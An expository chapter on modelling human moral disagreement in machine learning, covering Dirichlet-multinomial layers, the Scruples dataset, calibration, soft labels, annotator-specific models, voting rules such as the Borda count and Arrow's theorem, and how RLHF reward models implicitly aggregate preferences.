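An output of 0.6 may rest on five labels or on five hundred, and Bayesian statistics can measure how much uncertainty remains in each case. The calculation starts with a uniform prior, which treats every possible share of "acceptable" answers as equally likely. After a people answer "acceptable" and b answer "wrong", the updated belief about the share is a beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and b + 1. With three acceptances out of five, its mean is 0.57 and its standard deviation is 0.17, and there is a 95 per cent probability that the true share lies between 22 and 88 per cent. With 300 out of 500, the mean is 0.60, the standard deviation is 0.02, and the 95 per cent range is 56 to 64 per cent.

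An ordinary classifier's output can't distinguish uncertainty about what people will answer from disagreement among them. Its last layer, the softmax, turns each answer's score z_c into a single probability by dividing e^(z_c) by the sum of these exponentials over all the answers. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, point out that an output of 0.5 could mean an even chance that everyone will pick an answer, or certainty that half of them will.

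A Dirichlet-multinomial layer replaces the softmax. It sets α_c = e^(z_c) and uses these positive numbers as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible split of opinion. With two answers, this is the beta distribution. The mean share for each answer is α_c/A, where A is the sum of the α's, which equals the softmax output. A controls the spread, because a share with mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(A + 1). Parameters of 4 and 3 would represent the belief based on five labels, and parameters of 301 and 201 the belief based on five hundred.

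To train this layer, the developer needs the probability of the votes n_c that N annotators actually gave. It takes three steps to derive.

1. If the true shares are p_c and the annotators judge independently, the votes follow the multinomial distribution, with probability N!/∏n_c! × ∏p_c^(n_c).
2. The model doesn't have the true shares, only a density for them, which is Γ(A)/∏Γ(α_c) × ∏p_c^(α_c − 1). The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions, and for whole numbers Γ(k) = (k − 1)!.
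3. Multiply the two expressions and integrate over every possible split. The powers of p_c combine, and their integral is ∏Γ(n_c + α_c)/Γ(N + A), because a Dirichlet density has to integrate to 1.

The result is

P(votes | α) = N!/∏n_c! × Γ(A)/Γ(N + A) × ∏ Γ(n_c + α_c)/Γ(α_c)

and the loss is −log P. The version printed in the Scruples paper has Γ(N) and Γ(n_c) in place of the two factorials. Γ(0) is undefined, so that formula breaks down whenever an answer gets no votes. The factorials don't depend on the model's output, so a programmer can leave them out of the training loss altogether.

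The table compares two outputs that both have a mean of 0.6.

| Output for "acceptable" and "wrong" | Loss if five annotators vote 3–2 | Loss if all five accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 2.15 | 1.07 |
| 60 and 40 | 1.09 | 2.49 |

The larger numbers fit better if the panel divides, and the smaller ones fit better if it is unanimous. Training therefore raises A on items where panels repeatedly divide about 60–40, and lowers it where panels are usually unanimous but the model can't tell which way they will go. This requires at least two labels per item. With only one, P reduces to α_c/A, so A could take any value without changing the loss.

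A is an imperfect measure of model uncertainty, because the model learns it from the same items as the mean. The loss does not force A down on items unlike any in the training data, so the model may predict a narrow spread for them without any basis. Another approach is to sample many plausible settings of the model's parameters and measure how much their predictions differ. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) combines this approach with soft labels.

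### Scruples

Lourie and colleagues tested their layer on Scruples, a dataset they built to see whether a model could predict when a community would divide. Its main part contains 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 judgements. They come from the Reddit forum that also supplied the longer stories in ETHICS, but where Hendrycks and colleagues kept only stories with near-unanimous votes, Lourie and colleagues kept the divided ones as well. (*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses a later collection from the same forum, the Moral Dilemma Dataset.)

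Each anecdote describes something its author did or is thinking of doing. Readers vote by replying with an abbreviation for one of five verdicts. In one anecdote, the author shut the door on a salesperson before the salesperson could speak, and all seven voters sided with the author. In the development set, which Lourie and colleagues used for tuning, 54 per cent of judgements blamed the other person, 30 per cent blamed the author, 9 per cent blamed nobody, 5 per cent blamed everybody, and 2 per cent asked for more information.

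Lourie and colleagues wrote rules to find these verdicts in the text of the replies. They counted only direct replies to a post, to make the votes more independent. If a reply contained two verdicts, they took the first unless a word such as "but" came between them. They used the original text of each story, which a bot on the forum preserves, because authors sometimes edit their stories in response to comments. They checked a sample of 625 comments by hand. The average F1 score across the five verdicts was 0.92, and about 9 per cent of the replies that the rules had counted as blaming the author did not blame them. Such errors add some false disagreement to stories on which the voters were unanimous.

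The second part of the dataset has 10,000 pairs of short action descriptions, taken from the anecdotes' titles and matched at random. Five crowdworkers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Lourie and colleagues had screened these workers with MACE, which estimates annotators' reliability partly from how often they agree with others. The screening may therefore have excluded some sincere dissenters from a dataset meant to record disagreement.

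### The best attainable score

An average loss of 1.03 on the anecdotes could be close to the best possible or far from it, depending on how much people disagree. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimate the score of an ideal predictor that is given the true split of opinion on each item but not the particular votes.

1. Fit one Dirichlet distribution to the votes on all the items, by maximising the probability derived above. This describes how lopsided the community's splits tend to be.
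2. For each item, add its votes to the fitted parameters. The result is a distribution over that item's true split.
3. Draw a split from each of these distributions, score it as though it were a prediction, and average the results over thousands of repetitions.

With a uniform prior, step 2 gives parameters of 4 and 3 for the messages item, and step 3 gives an expected loss of 0.75. This is higher than 0.673 because the true share may not be 0.6, and an ideal predictor using a different share would fit these five votes less well.

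The entropy of the recorded votes is a simpler estimate, but it is too optimistic when there are few annotators. If a population splits 60–40, panels of five have an average entropy of only 0.56, because some are unanimous or nearly so by chance. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the same bias in emotion labels. In Lourie and colleagues' simulations, their estimator was wrong by about 0.1 per cent on data resembling the anecdotes, and by 1.1 per cent when each item had only three annotators.

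The simulations don't test the estimator's assumption that votes are independent. Forum users can read earlier comments, although the reply box appears above them. If early comments sway later voters, some stories will have lopsided votes because of who commented first. No model could predict that from the story, so none could reach the estimated best score.

Lourie and colleagues trained several models, of which RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, did best. These are its losses on the test items.

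| | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| RoBERTa with majority labels | 1.046 | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa with the Dirichlet-multinomial layer | 1.030 | 0.566 |
| Estimated best attainable | 0.742 | 0.498 |

On the anecdotes, the new Dirichlet-multinomial layer closed only about a twentieth of the gap between RoBERTa and the estimated best performance. Even this gain seems to come from using all the votes rather than from the layer itself. On the development set, RoBERTa's loss was 1.043 with majority labels and 1.027 with either plain soft labels or the layer. For the pairs of actions, it was 0.578 with majority labels and 0.570 with either alternative. Training on raw vote counts gives a story with a thousand votes a thousand times the weight of a story with one, and its loss on the anecdotes was 1.045, no better than with majority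 labels.

Plain soft labels are simpler, so they are the sensible default for a developer who only wants the predicted shares. But the comparison doesn't fully test the layer. Cross-entropy scores only the mean of the predicted distribution, so it doesn't reward a model for predicting a wider spread on items where its mean is wrong. A wider spread on those items would help a developer decide which ones to send to more annotators.

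Lourie and colleagues also had 1,000 more crowdworkers judge the same 20 pairs of actions, and fitted a model in which each person's answers depend on a few underlying traits. The traits explained little of the variation. The researchers suspect that pairing actions at random made many comparisons harder, since the two actions were often unrelated.

### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. The usual measure for classifiers is expected calibration error. To calculate it, the developer sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

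This measure is misleading if the developer checks accuracy against majority labels. If annotators split 60–40 in favour of "acceptable" on each of a hundred items, a model that outputs 0.6 for every item describes their opinions perfectly. But "acceptable" is always the majority label, so the model has 100 per cent accuracy and 60 per cent confidence, which gives a calibration error of 0.4. A model that outputs 1.0 every time has an error of zero. Developers who want to predict disagreement should therefore compare the model's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label.

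Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found this reversal in real data. For each pair of sentences, 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from the other. When measured against majority labels, a model trained on majority labels had a calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.10 for one trained on soft labels. When measured against the share of annotators who chose each label, the errors were 0.09 and 0.03 respectively.

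Some simple methods make a model less confident without collecting more labels. *Temperature scaling* divides all the model's scores by a number T, chosen on held-out data, before the softmax. But T is the same for every item. If a model outputs 0.85 for "acceptable" on the messages item, a T of about 4.3 lowers this to 0.6. The same T would lower an output of 0.99 for "wrong" on the blackmail item to 0.75, which would imply that a quarter of people find blackmail acceptable. *Label smoothing* has a similar problem because it moves every training label the same distance towards an even split.

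Kohli compared label smoothing at five strengths with real soft labels, measuring how well the entropy of the model's predictions correlated with the entropy of people's answers. This correlation shows whether the model is least certain on the items that divide people. It was 0.45 to 0.49 with smoothing, 0.49 with majority labels and 0.64 with soft labels. On the most divided third of items, the heaviest smoothing came slightly closer than soft labels to the annotators' split, but on the clearest third its error was more than twice that of soft labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) also reports a lower KL divergence from annotators with soft labels (0.36) than with label smoothing (0.47).

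### Results from 2025 and 2026

Other recent experiments support training on soft labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared them with majority labels on three datasets covering sentence pairs, politeness and ambiguous images. Soft labels reduced KL divergence by 32 per cent on average without lowering accuracy on any dataset. According to *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), an extensive earlier comparison found that two simple methods, training on soft labels and treating each annotator's judgement as a separate training example, beat more complicated ones.

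None of those datasets contains moral judgements. Falk and Lapesa used data that comes closer, labelled for the moral foundations and human values that a text expresses. They trained RoBERTa separately on majority labels and on soft labels, then measured the correlation between the entropy of its predictions and the entropy of the annotators' labels. Soft labels raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.25 on arguments about human values, from 0.29 to 0.41 on Reddit posts, and from 0.51 to 0.54 on tweets. F1 scores against the majority label fell slightly on all three.

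The soft-label model erred toward excessive doubt instead of overconfidence, and was often unsure about Reddit posts on which annotators agreed. A moral system with the same fault could treat a clear case such as blackmail as controversial. Falk and Lapesa suggest stopping training earlier, or using a loss that treats clear items differently from those that divide annotators.

Falk and Lapesa also tested Flan-T5, a language model that writes its answers as text. Training it on each item repeated once per annotator worked badly. On the tweets, the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' was almost zero. The model did much better when they trained it to write how many annotators out of 30 would choose a label.

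Developers can also skip training and ask a large language model how people's judgements would split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tried this with judgements about hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbots' answers. Asking for a percentage worked better than asking for a single answer ten times and counting the results. They also compared ordinary chat models with versions trained to reason through problems that have checkable answers. On a random sample of items, the reasoning versions came closer to the human split in 62 per cent of comparisons. On items where the minority included at least two annotators and made up between a third and a half of the total, the reasoning versions came closer in only 18 per cent.

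The messages item would fall into that divided group. A plausible explanation is that training on problems with one right answer teaches a model to settle on a single answer. Asking the ordinary chat models to reason step by step usually improved their predictions, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. But Ni and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and related models, which are now well behind the best available. Newer models may do better or worse.

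Sauter and Schirmer compared the probabilities that language models gave to each option in moral dilemmas with the share of people who chose that option. Larger models agreed with people's choices more often, but models that agreed more often weren't necessarily better calibrated. Some models were undecided on many dilemmas, which Sauter and Schirmer attribute to randomness in the models' answers rather than the difficulty of the dilemmas.

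### Shared tasks

In a shared task, organisers release a dataset and teams compete to predict hidden test labels. The main series on disagreement is Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), which had editions in 2021 and 2023. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition. Fifteen teams submitted predictions on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and sentence pairs. They could predict the soft label for each item, each annotator's own label, or both.

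Earlier editions scored soft labels by cross-entropy, but a perfect prediction then scores 0.673 when annotators split 60–40 and zero when they are unanimous. The 2025 organisers replaced it with distance measures, which always give a perfect match a score of zero. For irony labels, they used Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If a model predicts 0.85 and 0.15 when the annotators split 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.5.

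The winning system had an average distance of 0.42 on irony, compared with 0.52 for a baseline that gave every item the most common soft label. Its predicted share for each label was therefore off by about 21 percentage points on average. On the divided items, much of this error may come from the small panels. Items typically had only about five labels each, and even a model with the correct share for a 60–40 population would be an average of 0.33 away from the labels of a random panel of five.

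The top three teams all predicted each annotator's label and combined those predictions into a soft label. The second-placed team, whose system is described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), did this by showing a language model examples of each annotator's earlier answers. Other systems give each annotator a separate output layer. But on the two smallest datasets, a smaller model trained on the task data beat the large language models. Leonardelli and colleagues warn that every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these methods would predict the labels of new annotators.

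Another competition, EXIST, concerns sexism on social media, where moral views probably affect labels more than in paraphrasing. CLEF, the evaluation forum that hosts it, says the 2026 data include heart rate, eye movements and brain activity recorded while people viewed content that might be sexist. On one leaderboard from EXIST (2026), the best system had a normalised score of 0.59, on a scale where the annotators' own soft labels scored 1. It also had the worst cross-entropy of the top four systems, so the ranking depends heavily on the measure used.

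### Few annotators and the wrong annotators

Most datasets have three to five labels per item. To see how much having so few labels matters, Kohli repeatedly trained a model on random subsets of the 100 labels for each sentence pair and measured how much of the benefit of soft labels remained.

| Labels per item | Share of the gain in matching the split | Share of the gain in tracking which items divide people |
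|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A model can match the split fairly closely with only a few labels per item, because it can pool evidence from similar items and the larger share is easy to estimate. Learning which items are contested takes more labels. In conversations labelled for safety, three labels per item gave 90 per cent of the gain in matching the split but 62 per cent of the gain in identifying contested items. The exact numbers may differ for moral judgements, but five annotators per item are probably too few if the developer wants the model to flag contested items for a person to review. The median anecdote in Scruples has eight votes.

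Collecting more labels from the same group doesn't help if the group is unrepresentative. The voters in Scruples are Reddit users who chose to comment on a stranger's quarrel. If 300 out of 500 of them accept the snooping, the standard deviation of 0.02 describes uncertainty only about people like them. Only 40% of the public might accept it, and more votes on the forum wouldn't reveal that. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another and urge developers to consider the norms of their own users.

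Soft labels also preserve slips and misreadings, so developers need to correct these before training, just as they would before taking a vote.

### From a predicted split to a decision

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60 per cent of the relevant population would accept reading a partner's messages. A system that only reports opinion can give that figure, but when a suspicious partner asks a home assistant for the messages, it must either show or withhold them. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* points out that scores for soft labels measure how well a model matches the split in human judgements, not how good its decisions are.

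If the assistant follows the larger share, it will show the messages, just as it would after training on the majority label. The 40 per cent who object will affect its prediction but not its decision. The developer could instead have it refuse whenever more than a quarter of people object. She would then have to justify that threshold, and one that makes sense for private messages may be unreasonable for parsley on a roommate's eggs.

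## Modelling each annotator and combining their votes

A predicted split of 60 to 40 doesn't show who objects to reading a partner's messages or what those people would prefer instead. A developer who has kept each person's labels can train a model to predict how individual annotators, such as Anna or Dora, would answer a new question. The developer can then treat the predicted answers as votes and offer more than two options.

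### A layer for each annotator

*Learning Moral Diversity* builds this kind of model for the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. For each moral foundation, the model predicts whether a particular annotator would find the virtue, the vice or neither in a tweet. It learns from triples of a tweet, an annotator and that annotator's label, and it predicts in three steps.

1. BERT, a language model from 2018, converts the tweet into 768 numbers that represent its content. All 23 annotators share this encoder.
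2. A second layer condenses those numbers. In the simpler version, it produces one score for each of the three answers. In the more flexible version, it produces 256 numbers.
3. The *Annotator Layer* adjusts the result for one person. The simpler version adds three numbers of the annotator's own, called biases, to the three scores. The flexible version computes the scores from the 256 numbers, using a separate set of weights for each annotator. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities.

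Suppose the simpler version gives the messages item shared scores of 0.4 for "acceptable" and 0 for "wrong", giving a probability of 0.60 for "acceptable". If Dora's biases are −1 and +1, her scores become −0.6 and 1.0, and the probability that she accepts the snooping falls to 0.17. The same biases apply to every item, so if the shared scores for reading a postcard are 3 and 0, her predicted probability of accepting it falls from 0.95 to 0.73, although she has no objection to it. The flexible version can learn that she objects only to secret reading if she has labelled enough examples.

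The researchers tested how well each version predicted individual labels on new tweets. Plain BERT, without the extra layer, had a mean F1 score of 62.6 out of 100. The simpler version scored 66.8 and the flexible one 72.8. Some improvement was likely, because plain BERT gives the same answer for every annotator and can't match them all when they disagree. The size of the gain suggests that the differences between annotators are fairly consistent.

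Those differences aren't necessarily moral. The model did about as well when the researchers replaced the learned biases with a measure of how often each annotator used each label, so the simpler version's gain may come mostly from some annotators seeing moral content in tweets more readily than others. The flexible version's larger gain is better evidence that annotators respond differently to particular kinds of text.

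The model only has layers for people whose labels were in the training data, so it can't predict what a new user of a home assistant would think. (*Learning Moral Diversity* cites work by Golazizian and colleagues on adapting such models to new people using a few labels from each.) The researchers also had no demographic data, so they couldn't check whether the patterns they found were related to the annotators' politics or background.

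The researchers also merged the model's predictions by averaging them across all 23 annotators and choosing the most probable answer. Judged against merged human labels, the flexible version did substantially worse than BERT trained directly on those labels, while the simpler version did about as well as BERT. The researchers attribute the poor result to gaps in the data. The average annotator labelled only about a seventh of the tweets, and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common, so the model has to predict how people would label topics they never saw. The comparison also involves different groups of annotators, since each merged human label comes from the three to eight people who saw the tweet, while the model's average includes all 23.

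### Separate models and juries

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran published an earlier design in 2022, a multi-task model that treats predicting each annotator's labels as a separate task. It has a shared encoder and a separate output layer for each annotator. The flexible Annotator Layer is a closely related design.

Álvarez and Araque (2024), in *Moral Disagreement over Serious Matters*, trained a separate, full copy of BERT on each annotator's labels. They then trained another model to predict the majority label from each tweet's text and the labels these copies predicted. They report large improvements over a model given only the text. However, a copy trained on one annotator's labels can't learn from the other annotators' labels, and *Learning Moral Diversity* notes that the copies' predictions varied a good deal because some annotators had labelled few tweets. The design also uses individual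 views only to predict the majority's, so Dora's objection would still be missing from the final label.

In *jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the developer decides whose views should count by specifying the make-up of a jury. The system selects annotators who fit, predicts each one's judgement and combines the predictions into a verdict. Suppose the model predicts that 30 per cent of people whose partner has searched their phone would accept such a search, compared with 70 per cent of everyone else. On a jury of twelve, about seven jurors would accept it if three seats went to people from the first group, and about five would if nine seats did.

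In an ordinary majority vote, the jury is whoever happened to do the labelling. Jury learning improves on this by making the developer choose the jurors openly, but it doesn't provide a reason for choosing three seats over nine. It also works only if the model can predict the jurors' views, and knowing which groups they belong to may not help much. According to a study by Orlikowski and colleagues that *Learning Moral Diversity* cites, models that use information about annotators often improve by learning individual habits, not patterns that demographic groups share. Unlike real jurors, predicted jurors also never hear each other's arguments.

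### A system that votes

Once a developer can predict individual judgements, she needs a way to combine them into a decision. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a complete system that does both for a self-driving car with failed brakes. They used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website.

1. *Collect.* Each voter compares pairs of outcomes, such as hitting a barrier and killing the passengers or swerving and killing pedestrians.
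2. *Learn.* The system describes each outcome x by 23 features, including the number of children and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. It estimates a list of weights β for each voter, one weight per feature. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where β·(x − z) is the weighted sum of the differences between the outcomes and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability.
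3. *Summarise.* The system averages all the voters' weights into one list, because a car about to crash has no time to consult 1.3 million models.
4. *Aggregate.* When a dilemma arises, the system applies a voting rule to the preferences that the averaged model implies.

Noothigattu and colleagues would use the vote only if the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle it.

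Nobody knows how the real voters would decide a new dilemma together, so the researchers checked the averaging step on its own. They compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a vote among the individual models, estimating that winner by sampling. The two matched in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten. Averaging is therefore a good shortcut on this data, but the test did not measure whether the individual models are accurate.

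The individual models may be unreliable, because the system had to estimate 23 weights for each voter from only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation with ten features and 20 voters, the system identified the correct winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 per cent of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across voters. That is plausible for random errors, but a mistake that most voters share will remain. Smaller projects can collect better data. In a related project on distributing donated food, the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many made as many as 100 comparisons, and their models predicted their choices about 90 per cent of the time.

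### Plurality and the Borda count

The voting rule can affect the outcome as much as the annotators' votes do. Suppose the five annotators rank three options for the person who suspects an affair: read the messages, ask the partner directly or do nothing.

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben and Chloe | Read | Ask | Do nothing |
| Dora and Emil | Ask | Do nothing | Read |

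*Plurality* counts only first choices, so "read" wins by three votes to two. The *Borda count* uses the whole ranking. With three options, each annotator gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. "Ask" gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, "read" gets 3 × 2 = 6, and "do nothing" gets 2. "Ask" wins because nobody ranks it last.

Three of the five annotators prefer "read" to both "ask" and "do nothing", so "read" would win a head-to-head vote against either. Many people would still think "ask" is the better decision for a divided group, since everyone can tolerate it.

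The Borda count also depends on which options are on the ballot. If the developer removes "do nothing", which nobody ranked first, "read" beats "ask" by 3 points to 2. If she then adds "ask in a text message", and everyone ranks it just below asking in person, "ask" wins again by 7 points to 6. This is a practical problem when a language model writes the options, because it may produce several versions of the same answer.

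Voters can also exploit the rule. If Anna and Ben pretend that asking is the worst option, "ask" falls to 5 points and "read" wins with 6.

### What averaging does to minorities

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that once the system has averaged the voters' models, the option with the highest average score is a winner under plurality, the Borda count and most other common voting rules, so they don't have to choose one. The proof covers any rule that treats the options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

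This works because the averaged model represents a single typical voter whose preferences vary at random. The variation is the same for every option, so the option with the highest average score is also the most likely to come first and to win any head-to-head comparison. Such a model can't represent two camps like Anna's and Dora's, so the rules might still pick different winners when applied to the real voters.

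Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how averaging treats a minority. They assume two groups, each with members who share the same views, and measure how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins a smaller proportion of these disagreements than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge.

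Some geometry helps to explain this result. Picture each group's weights as an arrow, with both arrows the same length and an angle θ between them. If a share α of the population belongs to the minority, the averaged arrow lies at an angle φ from the majority's, where

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority wins φ/θ of the disputes. A minority of 40 per cent wins about 40 per cent of disputes when the arrows are 30 degrees apart, 37 per cent at 90 degrees and 26 per cent at 150 degrees. Averaging is therefore least fair to a minority that disagrees with the majority about almost everything.

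Strategic voting makes this worse. Feffer and colleagues look for stable outcomes, in which neither group could do better by changing the preferences it reports. Sometimes no such outcome exists, and in every stable outcome they find, the majority wins every dispute.

One remedy is to share out decisions over time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies rules that do this and tests them on Moral Machine preferences over 100 rounds of decisions. A simple rule of this kind divides each voter's weight by one plus the number of decisions they have won. In the first dispute, Anna's side has a weight of 3 and Dora's has 2, so Anna's side wins. Its weight then falls to 1.5, so Dora's side wins the second. Over five disputes, Anna's side wins three and Dora's wins two.

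That seems fair for distributing donated food but much less fair for a home assistant, which would show the messages to three suspicious partners and refuse two others in the same situation. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to "checkerboard" laws for a similar reason. He argued that a legislature divided over abortion shouldn't compromise by banning it only for women born in even years, because the state would then be treating people differently without a principle to justify it.

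Proportional rules treat votes as claims that deserve a fair share of influence. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which builds on the work of Noothigattu and colleagues, has a different aim. It looks for rules whose results come as close as possible to an approximate "ground-truth ethical principle". On that approach votes are evidence, so the reliability of the voters matters more than whether each side wins its share. (Some researchers also hold votes between moral theories, as *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) does with the Moral Machine data.)

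### Arrow's theorem

A developer might hope to find a voting rule without any of these faults. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is impossible for a large class of rules. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- *Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
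- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no one person's preferences always decide the group's.

The Borda count fails the independence condition, since removing "do nothing" reversed the order of "read" and "ask". Deciding each pair of options by majority vote meets all three conditions but may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three annotators rank the options, from best to worst, as "read, ask, do nothing", "ask, do nothing, read" and "do nothing, read, ask". By two votes to one, the group prefers "read" to "ask", "ask" to "do nothing", and "do nothing" to "read".

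The theorem doesn't rule out majority voting between two labels, such as "acceptable" and "wrong", because a simple majority meets all the theorem's conditions when there are only two options. The theorem also assumes that people could rank the options in any order. If the options run from least to most intrusive, and each annotator likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority votes can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

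Arrow's framework also leaves out how strongly people feel. A developer could escape the theorem by asking annotators to score the options and adding up the scores, but she would have to assume that 8 out of 10 means the same to Anna as it does to Dora. She also can't infer how strong a preference is from how common it is. Noothigattu and colleagues make this point about the earlier kidney exchange study, which used such frequencies as weights. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, it doesn't follow that treating the young patient is nine times as valuable.

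### The discursive dilemma

Votes can also produce contradictions when a judgement depends on reasons. Suppose all five annotators agree that reading the messages is wrong if and only if the partner is entitled to privacy and the suspicion is too weak to override that entitlement.

| Annotator | Was the partner entitled to privacy? | Is the suspicion too weak to override it? | Is reading the messages wrong? |
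|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | No | No |
| Dora | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emil | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority answers are not. A majority accepts each of the two reasons for calling the snooping wrong, yet a majority also concludes that it isn't wrong. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method of combining judgements on linked questions, including majority voting, can always give consistent answers if it accepts any consistent set of individual judgements, treats all the people and all the questions alike, and decides each question only from people's answers to that question.

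Training on the verdicts will therefore produce a system that accepts the snooping, while training on the reasons and applying the agreed rule will produce one that rejects it. This matters little if the system outputs only a verdict, but it becomes a problem when the system must also give reasons, because the majority's reasons don't support the majority's verdict. A company that let the public vote separately on each written rule for its language model could get the same kind of contradiction.

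Neither solution is obviously better. Voting on the verdict follows what people think about the case itself, while voting on the reasons gives a decision that the system can justify. Voting on the reasons suits a system whose decisions people need to be able to challenge, but in this example it would overrule three of the five annotators.

### The hidden vote in preference learning

Developers of language models often hold a vote without meaning to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. If u(a) is the score of answer a, the standard reward model predicts that people will prefer a to b with probability

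e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, whoever is judging. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as which annotator made the comparison. They prove that with hidden context, the reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count.

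The proof assumes that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the model can assign any scores. The argument has three steps, leaving aside a small term that keeps the scores finite.

1. Training adjusts the scores until the model's predicted number of wins for each answer, added up over all its comparisons, equals the actual number.
2. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the answers that actually win more often must end up with higher scores.
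3. An answer's Borda points come from the same wins, because each annotator gives it one point for every option they rank below it.

If the five annotators compare every pair among "read", "ask" and "do nothing", "ask" wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with "read" and all of those with "do nothing". Its shares add up to 1.4, compared with 1.2 for "read" and 0.4 for "do nothing". Multiplying these totals by five gives the same 7, 6 and 2 points as before. The model's best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for "ask", 1.24 for "read" and 0 for "do nothing". With these scores, it predicts that annotators will prefer "ask" to "read" 58 per cent of the time, but only 40 per cent of them do.

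The choice of comparisons can change this result. If annotators never compare "ask" with "do nothing", the best-fitting scores put "read" first. Because the reward model behaves like a Borda count, annotators have the same incentive as Borda count voters to misreport their preferences. For example, Anna and Ben could put "read" first by claiming to prefer "do nothing" to "ask".

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If reading about the grant is one point worse for each of the richer 80 per cent of students and 20 points better for each of the others, mentioning it has an average benefit of 3.2 points. But four out of five comparisons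 would favour leaving it out.

The two methods agree if the hidden differences between people act like random noise that is the same for every answer. But in general, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because comparisons don't record how strong each preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always desirable, since people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

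One proposed method trains the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range can reveal hidden disagreement. A test of the method used a dataset in which people had judged half the comparisons by how helpful the answers were and the other half by how harmless they were. In one version, differences between the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, 77 per cent with only the harmlessness comparisons and 53 per cent with both. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the method detected the conflict between the two standards, even though the model had no information about which one applied to each comparison.

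A standard reward model trained on both halves preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25 per cent of prompts designed to elicit harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues reduced this to 13 per cent by judging each answer by the low end of its predicted range of scores, which made the model only slightly less accurate at identifying the more helpful answer. The conflict in this data came from two sets of instructions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about moral disagreement between people. The same cautious rule would probably reject "read" in the messages item, because two annotators strongly object to it. That may be a good decision, but the rule comes close to giving a minority a veto.

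### Does voting avoid the moral questions?

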